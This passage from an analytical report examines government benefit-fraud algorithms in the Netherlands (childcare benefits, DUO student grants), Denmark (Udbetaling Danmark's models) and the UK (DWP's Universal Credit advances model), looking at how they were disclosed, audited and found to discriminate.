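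Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks the claim afterwards. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule: a parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided the parent had acted on purpose or with gross negligence, they also refused a payment plan.

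In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of organised fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. The parents, many of whom had a migration background, could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. In court the authority handed over incomplete files, so the judges could not see how the investigation had started. Years later, when parents asked for their own files, some received pages that officials had blacked out almost entirely.

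González Pérez also went to the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. In August 2017 the ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. A legal adviser inside the tax authority had reached a similar view that March and recommended compensation, but parliament did not see her memo until late 2020.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers, who have a constitutional duty to inform parliament but often gave partial answers. From 2018 reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL published internal documents that showed how much those answers had left out. In November 2019 an official inquiry led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias" in the handling of the Eindhoven group. A parliamentary committee published its report,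 *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By then it was clear that the authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them on low incomes (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021).

### Childcare benefits: the risk model

The Eindhoven parents had come under suspicion through their childminding agency. Separately, the tax authority had been running a risk model on childcare claims in general since 2013, but the model took much longer to become public.

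Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the fullest public account of the model. The model gave each application a score for the risk that it was inaccurate, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. They did not learn why the model had picked an application, so they had little to go on except its high score. One variable was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, which DutchNews.nl (2021) gives as "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants without it got a higher score. The model also adjusted itself as results came in, and over time it concentrated on households with lower incomes. Amnesty International concluded that the use of nationality was direct discrimination.

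The Dutch data protection authority had already established in July 2020, after reports by Trouw and RTL, that the tax authority had used nationality. The regulator's investigators could demand internal documents, a power that González Pérez and the reporters lacked. They found that the tax authority had broken the law by keeping records of second nationalities that it should have deleted, using nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and using nationality when looking for organised fraud. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

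The public learned of the wrongful accusations in 2017 and 2018, three or four years after the Eindhoven parents lost their benefits. In 2020, seven years after the model's introduction, it learned that the model used nationality, and in 2021 it learned how the model worked. Outsiders had then reached the second level on the scale of disclosure, the system's purpose and data, but had no copy of the model to test. The cases of González Pérez's clients could not have given them this information, because the tax authority had picked those parents through their agency. Whatever the parents had in common was evidence about the authority's fraud team and not directly about the software.

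The state promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those with larger losses. Nearly 70,000 people applied. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them and was still working out the full losses of many.

### How DUO chose which students to check

The second case concerns DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get larger grants, which in 2024 were about €297 a month in vocational education, compared with €91 for those living at home. After a newspaper reported in 2009 that students were cheating, the government changed the law. From December 2011 DUO only had to show it was plausible that a student did not live at their registered address, rather than prove that the student lived with their parents. It could also send people to the student's home and impose fines.

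Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes how DUO chose its targets between 2012 and June 2023. A formula gave every student with the larger grant a score from 0 to 180. Students got points based on the combination of their age and the distance to their parents' address, with more points for younger students and shorter distances. The formula multiplied these points by a factor for the type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. With 100 points for age and distance, a student at one of the two lowest vocational levels scored 120 and a university student scored 80.

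The formula involved no machine learning. Officials from the ministry, DUO and several municipalities had exchanged ideas for it at a workshop in March 2010, and they adjusted it based on whether the results seemed logical to them. Reviewers later found no analysis behind the factors. Education was a plausible factor to include because vocational students do live with their parents more often, but that is not evidence that a vocational student who claims to have moved out is lying.

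Next, DUO staff checked the list by hand, starting with the highest scores. Their criteria made them more likely to select students who were registered with relatives or in crowded homes, and less likely to select those in student housing or living alone. Contractors then visited the selected students unannounced. If nobody was in, they could question the neighbours.

Amir, a vocational student with three side jobs, had a room at his aunt and uncle's. According to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* (2023), investigators visited six times, always between nine and five, and never found anyone home. They asked two neighbours whether a student lived there, and both mentioned only a Moroccan couple and their young son. On that basis DUO reclaimed more than €2,000 and fined him another €1,000. Since 2012, DUO had made close to 25,000 visits,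 found abuse in almost 10,000 cases, reclaimed €13.2 million and imposed €7.4 million in fines. The number of visits may be higher, as *Motie van de leden Ergin en Beckerman* (2024) puts it at about 26,800 for 2012 to 2022.

### Who noticed, and when

An early clue came in 2020, when DUO accidentally sent an email to a student and 28 others without hiding the addresses, and the student saw that only a few of the surnames were Dutch. The student's lawyer raised this with DUO, which replied indignantly that its criteria were objective. He raised it again in court, but the judges did not look into the profile.

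PwC's *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, which the education minister later commissioned, identified four clear signals of possible bias between 2010 and 2023 that DUO had not handled carefully enough. After the childcare scandal, the ministry checked twice whether the student profile used ethnicity. Both times it found that the profile did not, and in 2017 it concluded that there could therefore be no discrimination. Asking an agency for its list of variables has the same weakness. Such a list would have exposed the childcare model, which included nationality, but DUO's list looked harmless.

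In June 2023 reporters from the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the news programme NOS op 3 approached 70 lawyers, and 32 shared information on 376 cases. In 367 of them, or 98 per cent, the student had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). DUO's figures showed that more than 6,000 students had objected to its decisions, a fifth of them successfully, and that almost 1,500 had gone to court, where about a quarter won. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped DUO from using the profile, ordered it to select students at random and commissioned outside research.

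By then the formula had been in use for 11 years. The government had mentioned a risk profile in the explanatory notes to the 2011 law, and DUO had told judges about it in at least 11 district court cases. Even so, most of the ten lawyers Amnesty International interviewed first learned of the profile from the press. From 2022 DUO had a standard text for telling students about the profile, but it did not mention the type of education. Members of parliament asked why the public algorithm register had no entry for student finance (Tweede Kamer, 2023). They also called it naive, at best, to think that ethnicity played no role simply because the algorithm did not contain it.

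### What a pattern among clients can prove

Suppose that a group makes up 25 per cent of the people eligible for a benefit, and that 38 of a lawyer's 40 clients, or 95 per cent, belong to it. If the clients were independent random draws from everyone eligible, each would have a one-in-four chance of belonging to the group. The chance that exactly 38 do is

780 × 0.25³⁸ × 0.75²

where 780 is the number of ways to choose the two clients who do not belong. Adding the chances of 39 and 40 gives about 6 in 10²¹, or one in 170 billion billion. Coincidence is out of the question.

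But the calculation rules out only a random draw from everyone eligible, and a lawyer's clients aren't chosen that way. They are people whom the agency selected and investigators decided against, and who then objected in time and found this particular lawyer. If the agency accused people entirely at random, but the lawyer worked in a neighbourhood where nine in ten residents belonged to the group, there would be a 22 per cent chance that at least 38 of 40 clients belonged to it. A fair agency could therefore easily produce the same client list. Cases may also be linked. The Eindhoven parents all used one childminding agency, so 300 of their cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300 independent ones.

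Asking lawyers all over the country made it less likely that one office's clientele explained the result, but other problems remained. Lawyers with a striking story may have been readier to reply, and they judged their clients' backgrounds themselves. The 376 cases were also only about a quarter of those that had gone to court. If every student in the other three-quarters had been of Dutch origin, students with a migration background would have made up only about 24 per cent of the total, less than their 28 per cent share of grant recipients in 2014. That is very unlikely, but the survey could not rule it out. There is also some doubt about what the lawyers were counting, because Ergin, Beckerman and Bamenga (2024), in *Motie van het lid Ergin c.s*, describe the 376 as objections or appeals.

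The email covered only 29 people, but it was better evidence than the survey in one respect, because DUO had grouped the students itself and their choice of lawyer could not have affected who was included.

Settling the matter requires counting the group at every step, from the people eligible to those who objected, and checking people at random to find out how common abuse is in each group. DUO could not do the count alone because it did not record where students or their parents came from.

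The greatest drawback of this channel is that people have to be harmed before anyone can see a pattern. In principle a few cases could be enough. If five out of five clients belonged to a group with a 25 per cent share, the odds of that happening by chance would be about one in a thousand. But the cases were scattered among the 32 lawyers, who had handled about 12 each in more than ten years, and no single lawyer had much reason to count. By the time reporters did the counting, DUO had accused almost 10,000 students. Those who gave up early did not appear in any lawyer's files. Karima, a medical student whom Amnesty International interviewed, missed the six-week deadline for objecting, and DUO told her it could no longer correct its mistake.

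### What the reviews found

PwC had no data on individual backgrounds, so it looked at where students lived and found that students in neighbourhoods with many migrants were more likely to get a visit. The decisive figures came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which supplied totals on the origins of more than 300,000 students in May 2024. The foundation Algorithm Audit, which DUO had hired, analysed them and published the results for 2014, the last year before most higher education students lost the grant, in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024).

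| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the formula | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to have broken the rules | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 1,290 | 85.2% |

(The last row covers a whole calendar year, while the others follow students who had the grant on 1 February.)

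The lawyers were right that students with a migration background were overrepresented. Their figure of 98 per cent was higher than the share among all objectors, partly because they also counted students with a European migration background. They could not have known from their own files where the imbalance arose. The formula was twice as likely to rate students with a non-European background high risk as students of Dutch origin. Selection by hand then added more to the imbalance than the formula had. Among students whom the formula rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and pointed to the instructions, such as the rule to skip student housing, but did not investigate how the imbalance at this step arose. The objection procedure treated all groups alike.

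Calculated from the table, about 60 per cent of checks on students with a non-European background ended in a finding against them, compared with about 16 per cent of checks on everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings mostly to excessive checking. Extra checks explain the high total, but not why each check was more likely to end in a finding. Perhaps abuse was more common among the students whom staff selected from this group. Investigators may also have reached a finding more easily when, as with Amir, a student lived with relatives and the neighbours had a different idea of what a student looks like. DUO's random checks of 2014 and 2017 could have helped to test these explanations, but they were too small to compare groups.

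Those random checks found abuse by just under 4 per cent of students, against more than a third of those DUO selected with its profile. *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, Algorithm Audit's first report, therefore calls the profile effective. Amnesty International objects that the higher figure probably includes wrongful findings, since DUO needed so little proof, and that most of the selected students had done nothing wrong. I find the first objection stronger. A selection method that is right in a third of cases is not bad for a first filter, but DUO also decided, on thin evidence, whether its own selections were right.

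In February 2025 several of the auditors and their co-authors published a method for auditing algorithms without data on people's origins. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used software to cluster students by their characteristics, then tested whether the formula rated one cluster high risk more often than the rest. The worst-affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the group that the official statistics had identified. The method could give an agency an early warning, but DUO's formula awarded points for exactly those characteristics, so the software largely rediscovered the formula. The official statistics were still needed to show the students' origins.

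The data protection authority, which had announced an investigation after the press reports, published its findings on 11 November 2024. It found that DUO had never justified selecting students by education, age and distance, so the selection was discriminatory and the use of their data unlawful. The selection was direct discrimination and led to indirect discrimination against students with a migration background, as Computable, a Dutch technology publication, also reported.

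Thanks to these reviews, outsiders know the formula's purpose, data and weights, and the results of a fairness analysis. That covers most of the scale of disclosure and is much more than outsiders learned in the childcare case. What contractors did on home visits is less clear. Amnesty International filed an information request for the contractors' instructions on 10 September 2024 and had no decision when it published its report in November, although the law allows six weeks at most.

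### What the state paid back

The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, and in April it sent a letter of apology to about 5,000 students who had received a visit since 2019. It could not write to the others, because DUO no longer had their data.

Compensation followed a ruling by the district court of Overijssel on 29 October 2024. The case concerned a student whom DUO had selected for a visit because she was young, took a low-level vocational course and lived near her parent's home. The minister argued that the profile had only determined whom to visit and had not affected the finding. The court disagreed, held that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully through discrimination, and annulled the decision, as the minister reported to parliament in DUO's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. Earlier courts had known about the profile and accepted it as objective,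 but this court had Algorithm Audit's figures.

Two weeks later the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions from 2012 to June 2023 that rested on the profile and repay the students. The plan will cost €61 million, according to Holstege and colleagues. That is almost three times what DUO had reclaimed and imposed in fines by mid-2023, though students had also lost the larger grant for the months that followed. Students who had cheated will get their money back too, because nobody can now reliably tell them apart from the rest. Some innocent students may get nothing. DUO had accused Karima after comparing two address registers, without using the profile, so the reversal does not seem to cover her.

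The ministry still intends to return to risk-based checks. In September 2024 it told Amnesty International that it had not yet decided whether the new system would include an algorithm.

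## Denmark's benefit-fraud models and what a two-year investigation could not see

DUO's formula was eventually tested properly because Statistics Netherlands could supply figures on students' origins. In Denmark, Amnesty International investigated a much larger system for two years but never got to test it in this way. Officials met its researchers twice, but the researchers could not find out which groups of people the models selected.

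### One authority and its registers

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK, roughly "Payout Denmark") is the national authority that pays state pensions, child benefits and parental leave benefits, among others. Parliament created it in 2012 to take over payments from the municipalities. In 2021 it paid out about 241 billion kroner (€32 billion) to 2.4 million people, roughly half of Denmark's adults. UDK has no employees of its own. ATP, the country's largest pension company, provides its staff and computer systems. ATP is a self-governing institution set up by law in 1964. It designs the fraud controls and has hired an IT company, NNIT, to develop some of the models.

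A Joint Data Unit carries out the controls, linking records from different public registers. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists ten sources, including the population register (addresses, citizenship and family ties), the buildings register (floor area and number of rooms), and records of income, tax, student grants and cars. In a board statement, Udbetaling Danmark (2024) dates the unit to 2015 and counts nine registers from five public authorities, plus its own systems.

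The models cover only people who already receive a benefit. They produce an *undringsliste*, a list of cases that give officials reason to wonder. Control teams at UDK or in the municipalities take cases from the list, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate. UDK's control team handles 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, about 1,800 of them from the models. Most of the rest come from neighbours and other public authorities.

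### Four models out of as many as 60

Amnesty International's report says in its summary that, as of 2019, UDK was reportedly using about 60 models to find people likely to be committing fraud. Its chapter on the models says "up to 60", for fraud detection "and other purposes". The report takes the figure from *Når algoritmer sagsbehandler* ("When algorithms handle cases"), a study by Denmark's national human rights institution, Institut for Menneskerettigheder. The figure is best read as an upper limit for 2019, not as a count of fraud models in use today.

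Amnesty International obtained partly blacked-out documents on four of them.

**Really Single** checks people who get extra child allowance or pension because they live alone. It uses a method called an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits claimants into smaller groups by characteristics such as income or the size of their home. The model flags people who end up in a group of their own after only a few splits, because this means they are unusual. It might flag a pensioner living alone in a very large house, or one in a small, crowded flat.

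UDK uses **Model Abroad** to find pensioners and others who may have left Denmark without telling the agency. The model estimates the strength of a person's ties to other countries from information such as citizenship, border crossings, property and bank accounts. After testing these estimates on past investigations, UDK agreed with the control team to concentrate on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

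The Fictitious Employment model looks for parents who may have invented a job to qualify for parental leave benefits. Warning signs include a pay rise shortly before the leave and an employer owned by a relative. The model learned these patterns from 25 to 30 known cases, all from 2016. With so few examples, a single one changes the share of cases with a given characteristic by three or four percentage points.

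**Unusual Sickness Absence** groups similar patterns of sick leave and picks out those that do not fit. UDK blacked out so much of the document that the researchers could not list the data the model uses.

### How the researchers worked

The research ran from May 2022 to April 2024. It began with published work, including a 2019 analysis by the think tank Justitia, and with documents that Lighthouse Reports had obtained. The researchers then held two focus groups with disabled people and 34 interviews, nine of them with a total of 12 officials. They had trouble finding people UDK had investigated who were willing to talk, because many feared a backlash from the authorities.

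They also sent nine information requests to seven public bodies. Delay was not the main problem. The four municipalities answered in about two weeks and UDK in about a month. These responses took longer than the seven working days in Danish access law but came much faster than Rotterdam's.

The more serious problem was that UDK refused to release code and data and blacked out most information about the weights, arguing that fraudsters could use it to get around the controls. Danish access law lets an agency limit access where this is necessary to protect its control work, so UDK had a recognised ground for refusing. The researchers proposed a joint audit in January 2024, and UDK rejected it for the same reason. But a joint audit need not reveal a model to the public. In Amsterdam, for example, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and shared only totals.

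For other requests, UDK said it had nothing to release. When Amnesty International asked for figures on how the models classified different groups, UDK replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it constantly overwrote the list of high-risk cases. It had used performance measures when developing a model but had not documented them. Danish law obliges agencies to compile figures from their databases if a few simple commands are enough, and requesters can complain about blacked-out passages, in UDK's case normally to the national appeals board. Neither right helps a requester get records that the agency has deleted or overwritten.

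UDK refused to provide demographic data, but it does hold some facts about the groups people belong to, because it uses the population register, which records citizenship. It presumably meant that it does not keep these facts together with the risk classifications. It could still have counted the people it went on to investigate by citizenship.

| Level of disclosure | What outsiders learned | What they did not learn |
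|---|---|---|
| 1. That the system exists | The unit, and four models by name | How many models UDK uses now |
| 2. Its purpose and data | The registers, and some of the data used by three models | The full list of data for any of the four |
| 3. Its test results | How many cases three controls produced in 2023 | Results for each group, and the models' error rates |
| 4. The model itself | The relative importance of the data in Really Single | Code, exact weights, a working copy |
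| 5. One person's own score | The standard letter that Copenhagen sends to people under investigation | How a claimant could get their score |

The letter tells people that they "have been selected in a registry comparison" and that the municipality wants to check where they live. It says officials have combined information from several registers "based on certain criteria" and invites the recipient to send a lease or bank statements, but it does not mention a model or a score. An official in Copenhagen said that recipients often phoned to ask what the letter meant. Under the Public Administration Act, an authority must tell people about unfavourable facts in their case before it decides, but need not tell them that an algorithm led to the case. A claimant who asked for a score might find that UDK had already overwritten it.

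### How often the models were right

Shortly before publication, UDK gave Amnesty International figures on three of its controls for 2023.

| Control | Cases taken from the list | Investigations opened | Cases that ended with a benefit stopped or cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single status (Really Single) | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Unreported moves abroad (Model Abroad) | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Parental leave (includes Fictitious Employment) | 491 | 207 | 72 |

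Amnesty International calculates that 54 per cent of investigations into single status led to nothing, as did almost 90 per cent of those into moves abroad and 65 per cent of those into parental leave. These percentages are uncertain because, as UDK had warned, investigations opened in one year may end in another, so the successes in the last column may not all come from the investigations in the column before it. But Model Abroad's result is poor even with a generous allowance for this. If a third of its 351 investigations had still been open at the end of the year, its 36 successes would be only about 15 per cent of the rest.

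There are also no figures from random checks to compare UDK's models with. Rotterdam and DUO had both checked some people at random, so outsiders could see how much better their models did than chance. Unreported moves abroad are probably rare among pensioners, and a model that is right one time in ten may still be much better than random checks. An official in Copenhagen's control unit said of the cases UDK sent that "more often than not there is no fraud", but UDK's own control team wanted more cases from the models.

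### What the evidence on discrimination consists of

Amnesty International's researchers wanted to test how often these models flag each group but could not get the data, so none of Amnesty's claims about discrimination by the models rests on such a test. The 2023 figures are test results, but they cover all claimants together. The rest of the evidence is argument from the models' design, and some of the arguments are stronger than others.

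The argument about citizenship is the strongest. UDK confirms that Model Abroad uses citizenship, though it says citizenship has a low weight and can never produce more than a weak tie by itself. Even a low weight could in principle lead the model to flag one of two otherwise identical people and not the other. This does not establish whether the difference is large or legally justified. UDK says it flags only people who have both weak ties to Denmark and stronger ties elsewhere, which is a sensible way to look for someone who has moved.

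A model that looks for unusual households might flag more migrants. According to a 2022 study, 3 per cent of older people in the Danish majority live in extended families, compared with 22 per cent of those from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. But UDK's guidelines define cohabitation as sharing a household with someone one could legally marry, so a grandmother who lives with her son still counts as single. The model may flag her anyway, for an arrangement that breaks no rule, if it mainly counts people and rooms and doesn't consider family ties. The blacked-out passages make it impossible to tell whether it considers them.

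The researchers call the evidence on income inconclusive. UDK's documents explain that its Really Single model uses low income partly to find people who could hardly manage on their own money, since a hidden partner might be paying the bills. This makes poverty a ground for suspicion, but the researchers could not measure how many poor people the model flagged because of it.

Some of the interviews are about the rules rather than the models. One pensioner, whose wife had moved to a nursing home because of her disability, had to sign a letter confirming that they were still married and did not intend to separate. His story shows how intrusive such checks can be, but it does not show that a model selected him.

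UDK told the researchers that it tests for fairness by checking whether its models find roughly the same share of actual wrong payments in each group. This test does not measure how many innocent people the models flag. Suppose there are two groups, each with 1,000 claimants, 10 of whom receive money wrongly, and a model finds 8 of those 10 in each group. The model passes even if it also flags 20 innocent people in the first group and 100 in the second. UDK did not give the researchers any records of these tests, and it is unclear how it could compare groups without the demographic data it said it lacked.

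### Udbetaling Danmark's reply

Amnesty International published its report on 13 November 2024. Two weeks later the board of Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) sent the employment minister a statement accusing Amnesty of knowingly basing much of its criticism on false facts. UDK said that it had tried to correct these in meetings and letters, and that the final report did not reflect its corrections.

The board denied using sensitive personal data, including ethnicity and religion, and said the law did not allow it. It does use citizenship, which it does not regard as sensitive. It also denied that the Joint Data Unit used data from social media, phone companies, Google or private data suppliers, tracked people's movements, or worked with private detectives. The unit's location data came from people's contact with municipalities and regions, and from the population and business registers.

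The EU's AI Act bans systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. Amnesty International argues that UDK's models are social scoring of this kind, because they repeatedly rate people using data collected for other purposes, and a high rating can lead to an investigation. The board rejected the charge, saying that its controls have a clear purpose, are proportionate and serve to ensure correct payments, and that it does no profiling to predict future behaviour.

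The board stressed that no algorithm may stop or reduce a benefit. Caseworkers investigate each case, and the claimant can comment and appeal. The unit uses machine learning but no generative AI, and the board said there was no "black box", since staff fully understood the calculations. On proportionality, the board said that the automatic first step in its check on moves abroad could rule out 98 per cent of pensioners only by processing everyone's data. The 36 successful cases in 2023 were worth 9.2 million kroner, or about 256,000 each, and the same check had found 12.5 million by mid-November 2024. The board listed several bodies that oversee or audit its work. It said it had been as open as it could without giving away "recipes" for evasion, and that a parliamentary committee had received a fuller account in confidence in August 2023.

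This reply is partly convincing, since the sums for Model Abroad are a fair answer to anyone who counts only the failed investigations. The two sides may also mean different things by health data, which Amnesty International includes in its list of registers. The employment minister, Halsboe-Jørgensen (2024), explained in *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse om de faktuelle forhold* that location data includes the municipality or region where people use their health cards. The researchers had been unable to interpret an item in Really Single called "regional contact", which may record where someone sees a doctor but not why.

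Other parts are narrower than they sound. The unit may not use Facebook, but UDK confirmed that caseworkers may look at open profiles during an investigation. EU data protection law defines profiling to include analysing people's circumstances as well as predicting their behaviour. Even if citizenship is not sensitive data, using it can be discriminatory, as the Dutch regulator found in the childcare case. Staff may understand every calculation in a model without knowing how often it wrongly flags innocent people.

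### What has followed

Halsboe-Jørgensen sent the statement to parliament's digitalisation committee on 6 December 2024 with a short letter that repeated some of the statement's denials and announced no measures. The ministry had earlier told the researchers that it had no power to instruct UDK, but it considers the oversight adequate because UDK's board reports every year on data protection.

The data protection authority told Amnesty International in 2023 that it steps in when it receives inquiries or complaints. That is a weak safeguard when people do not know that a model selected them. Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the authority was examining how two public authorities used AI, with questions on data protection and employees' rights. This is not evidence of an inquiry into UDK. It is unclear whether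 the ombudsman or a court has taken up the models.

Meanwhile, the government has been preparing to use more AI. Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reported in September that a draft law would make it easier for public bodies to use AI on citizens' data and as support in casework, and that critics say it does not set clear enough requirements for human control. A month later, the deputy chair of the social workers' union warned about AI in municipal casework, according to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026).

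With a register, the researchers would at least have known how many models to ask about. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to enter high-risk systems in an EU database, but it is unclear whether Denmark plans a national register as well.

### Gladsaxe and other models that stopped

Public criticism has ended other Danish models. In 2018 Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, piloted a model to identify children at risk because of their social circumstances. It combined data on unemployment, health care and social conditions, and used more than 200 risk indicators. Gladsaxe needed the government's permission to combine the records, so the public debated the plan while it was still a trial, without outsiders first having to discover it. Many people saw it as an invasion of families' privacy, and the project ended in 2019.

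A journalist and researchers at the University of Copenhagen audited a national model, already in use, that predicted which jobseekers would be unemployed for a long time. They found that the model, which used "origin" as a variable, discriminated. The authorities dropped it after a public discussion in 2019. The claims about UDK did not come from such an audit.

In the third case, the IT company Schultz withdrew its ASTA tool, which also profiled jobseekers, in August 2022. The data protection authority had cast doubt on the tool's legal basis, according to an answer to parliament in Folketinget's *BEU Alm.del*. The same objection would be harder to make against UDK, because parliament has passed a law that expressly allows the Joint Data Unit to combine registers for fraud control. A challenge would have to show that the models discriminate or are disproportionate, and UDK did not keep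 or would not release the evidence needed to show this.

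## Universal Credit advances in the UK, 51 information requests and a tribunal case

Amnesty International sent nine information requests about Denmark's fraud models. In the UK, charities and members of the public have sent many more to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits, and one requester kept going for nearly four years. Much of this effort concerned a single machine-learning model that scores people who ask for an early payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

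### How the model scores a request

A new claimant can wait up to six weeks for a first payment of Universal Credit. People who cannot manage until then may ask for an advance of up to the amount they expect to receive, and DWP deducts it from later payments. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

DWP used to require an interview before paying an advance. After it began taking requests online, fraudsters took advantage. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments for parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in the first 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

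The model is one of several controls that followed. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes it in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the system's entry in the UK's algorithm register. It is a classifier, trained on the outcomes of past requests to sort new ones into high risk and not high risk. It uses data from the claim to calculate the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP pays most low-risk requests the same day and sends high-risk ones to an employee, who looks at the evidence and approves or declines them.

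The department adds a random sample of requests to those the model picks for review. It does not tell employees which requests the model picked or what scores they got, which makes it harder for staff to simply trust the model. Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims, by contrast, knew that a high score was the reason for the review. A person whose request DWP declines can ask again, and their Universal Credit claim goes ahead separately. DWP has not said which facts raise the score.

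### Who disclosed the model, and when

The sources disagree on when the model started. Trendall writes that DWP launched it in 2021, and UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* repeats the auditors' date of 2021–22. But *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) reports that DWP told a requester the model went live in May 2022. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives the same month. A trial followed by full use would explain both dates. In July 2022 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, noted that DWP's accounts for 2021–22 described a model on trial, which the department expected to use soon to stop payments before making them.

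Those accounts, together with an NAO report of 7 July 2022, were the first official confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect fraud in Universal Credit. The public learned of the model about two months after it went live, whereas Dutch students waited 11 years for DUO's formula to become widely known. No outsider had to discover the British model, although the charity's legal director, Ariane Adam, said DWP had refused many earlier requests for details of its automation.

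Affected people had little chance of noticing it. Someone the model flags by mistake typically gets the money a day late, and the employee who handles the request could not tell them why. The nearest British equivalent to the Dutch lawyers' client lists came from an MP, Kate Osamor. In January 2022 she told parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits DWP had suspended while its Risk Review Team examined their claims. She later obtained a national total of 177,638 suspended claims, of which DWP had reinstated 7,221. But her constituents' cases were not evidence about the advances model. DWP told a requester in 2023 that the team instead used data matching, which compares claimants' details with other records.

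### What 51 requests produced

Morgan Currie and Alli Spring of the University of Edinburgh studied what DWP tells people who ask about such systems. They searched WhatDoTheyKnow, mySociety's website for information requests, which publishes the replies. They used terms such as "fraud dwp algorithm" and found 51 requests sent between April 2018 and December 2024.

| Phase | Requests | Answered in full | Answered in part | Refused | Not held |
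|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to May 2022: data matching and fraud analytics | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2022 to February 2023: mainly the advances model | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2023 to December 2024: the advances model and newer ones | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

"Answered in full" means only that DWP cited no exemption. The three full answers in the first phase were about a data-matching service, and nobody got a full answer in the months after the advances model became public. DWP usually relied on section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law enforcement exemption, to withhold information.

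The requests produced 44 documents. By Currie and Spring's classification, DWP released ten complete, 17 with light or moderate redactions and 17 with heavy redactions. The complete documents were an organisation chart, minutes, a data strategy and general guides. The heavily redacted documents were all impact assessments. From these the public learned of four more models in development, which look for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing costs and undeclared savings. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) also reports one machine-learning model in use and four in development and testing.

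Four requesters received documents only after complaining to the regulator, the ICO. One had asked in February 2022 for impact assessments from the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service (IRIS), the unit that runs the model, and received eight a year later. Two others had asked about the advances model and a related risk-scoring tool. Their correspondence ended on 15 September 2023, 12 days after the Guardian reported that the ICO had warned DWP it risked contempt of court, which may have helped. The fourth received five assessments in March 2024, including a much less redacted copy of the one that covers the advances model. In the meantime, DWP had refused that assessment to other people, who did not complain to the ICO and received nothing.

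DWP was just as inconsistent with its fairness analysis of February 2024. After completing the analysis, it refused two requests for it or for an equality assessment of the model, then released a partly redacted version of the analysis in response to a request made in August 2024. In December 2023 someone asked for impact assessments of the four new models, and DWP replied that this work had not begun. But it had already released a redacted data protection assessment for one of the models in February 2023, and by March 2024 it had released all four to a different requester. Officials may have meant only the equality assessments, which the December requester had also asked for.

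Careless record-keeping probably explains part of this. A later tribunal case showed that DWP keeps no register of what it has released under the Act, so officials answering a new request may not know that a colleague has already sent the document to someone else.

### Why some requests did better

Requests for named documents were more successful than general questions. Between July 2019 and August 2021, four people asked for specific documents on Universal Credit and its data sources, and DWP released the documents with few redactions. People who asked how DWP used artificial intelligence against fraud usually got a partial answer or a refusal. Officials can redact the sensitive lines in a named document and release the rest, but a general question about fraud detection doesn't give them a document to redact.

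Naming a document did not guarantee its release, however. In autumn 2020 DWP refused three requests for particular documents about IRIS. The earlier successes mostly concerned agreements to share data with other agencies, which are less sensitive than fraud models. People who know a document's name are also more likely to know how to challenge a refusal, so their success cannot be attributed to wording alone.

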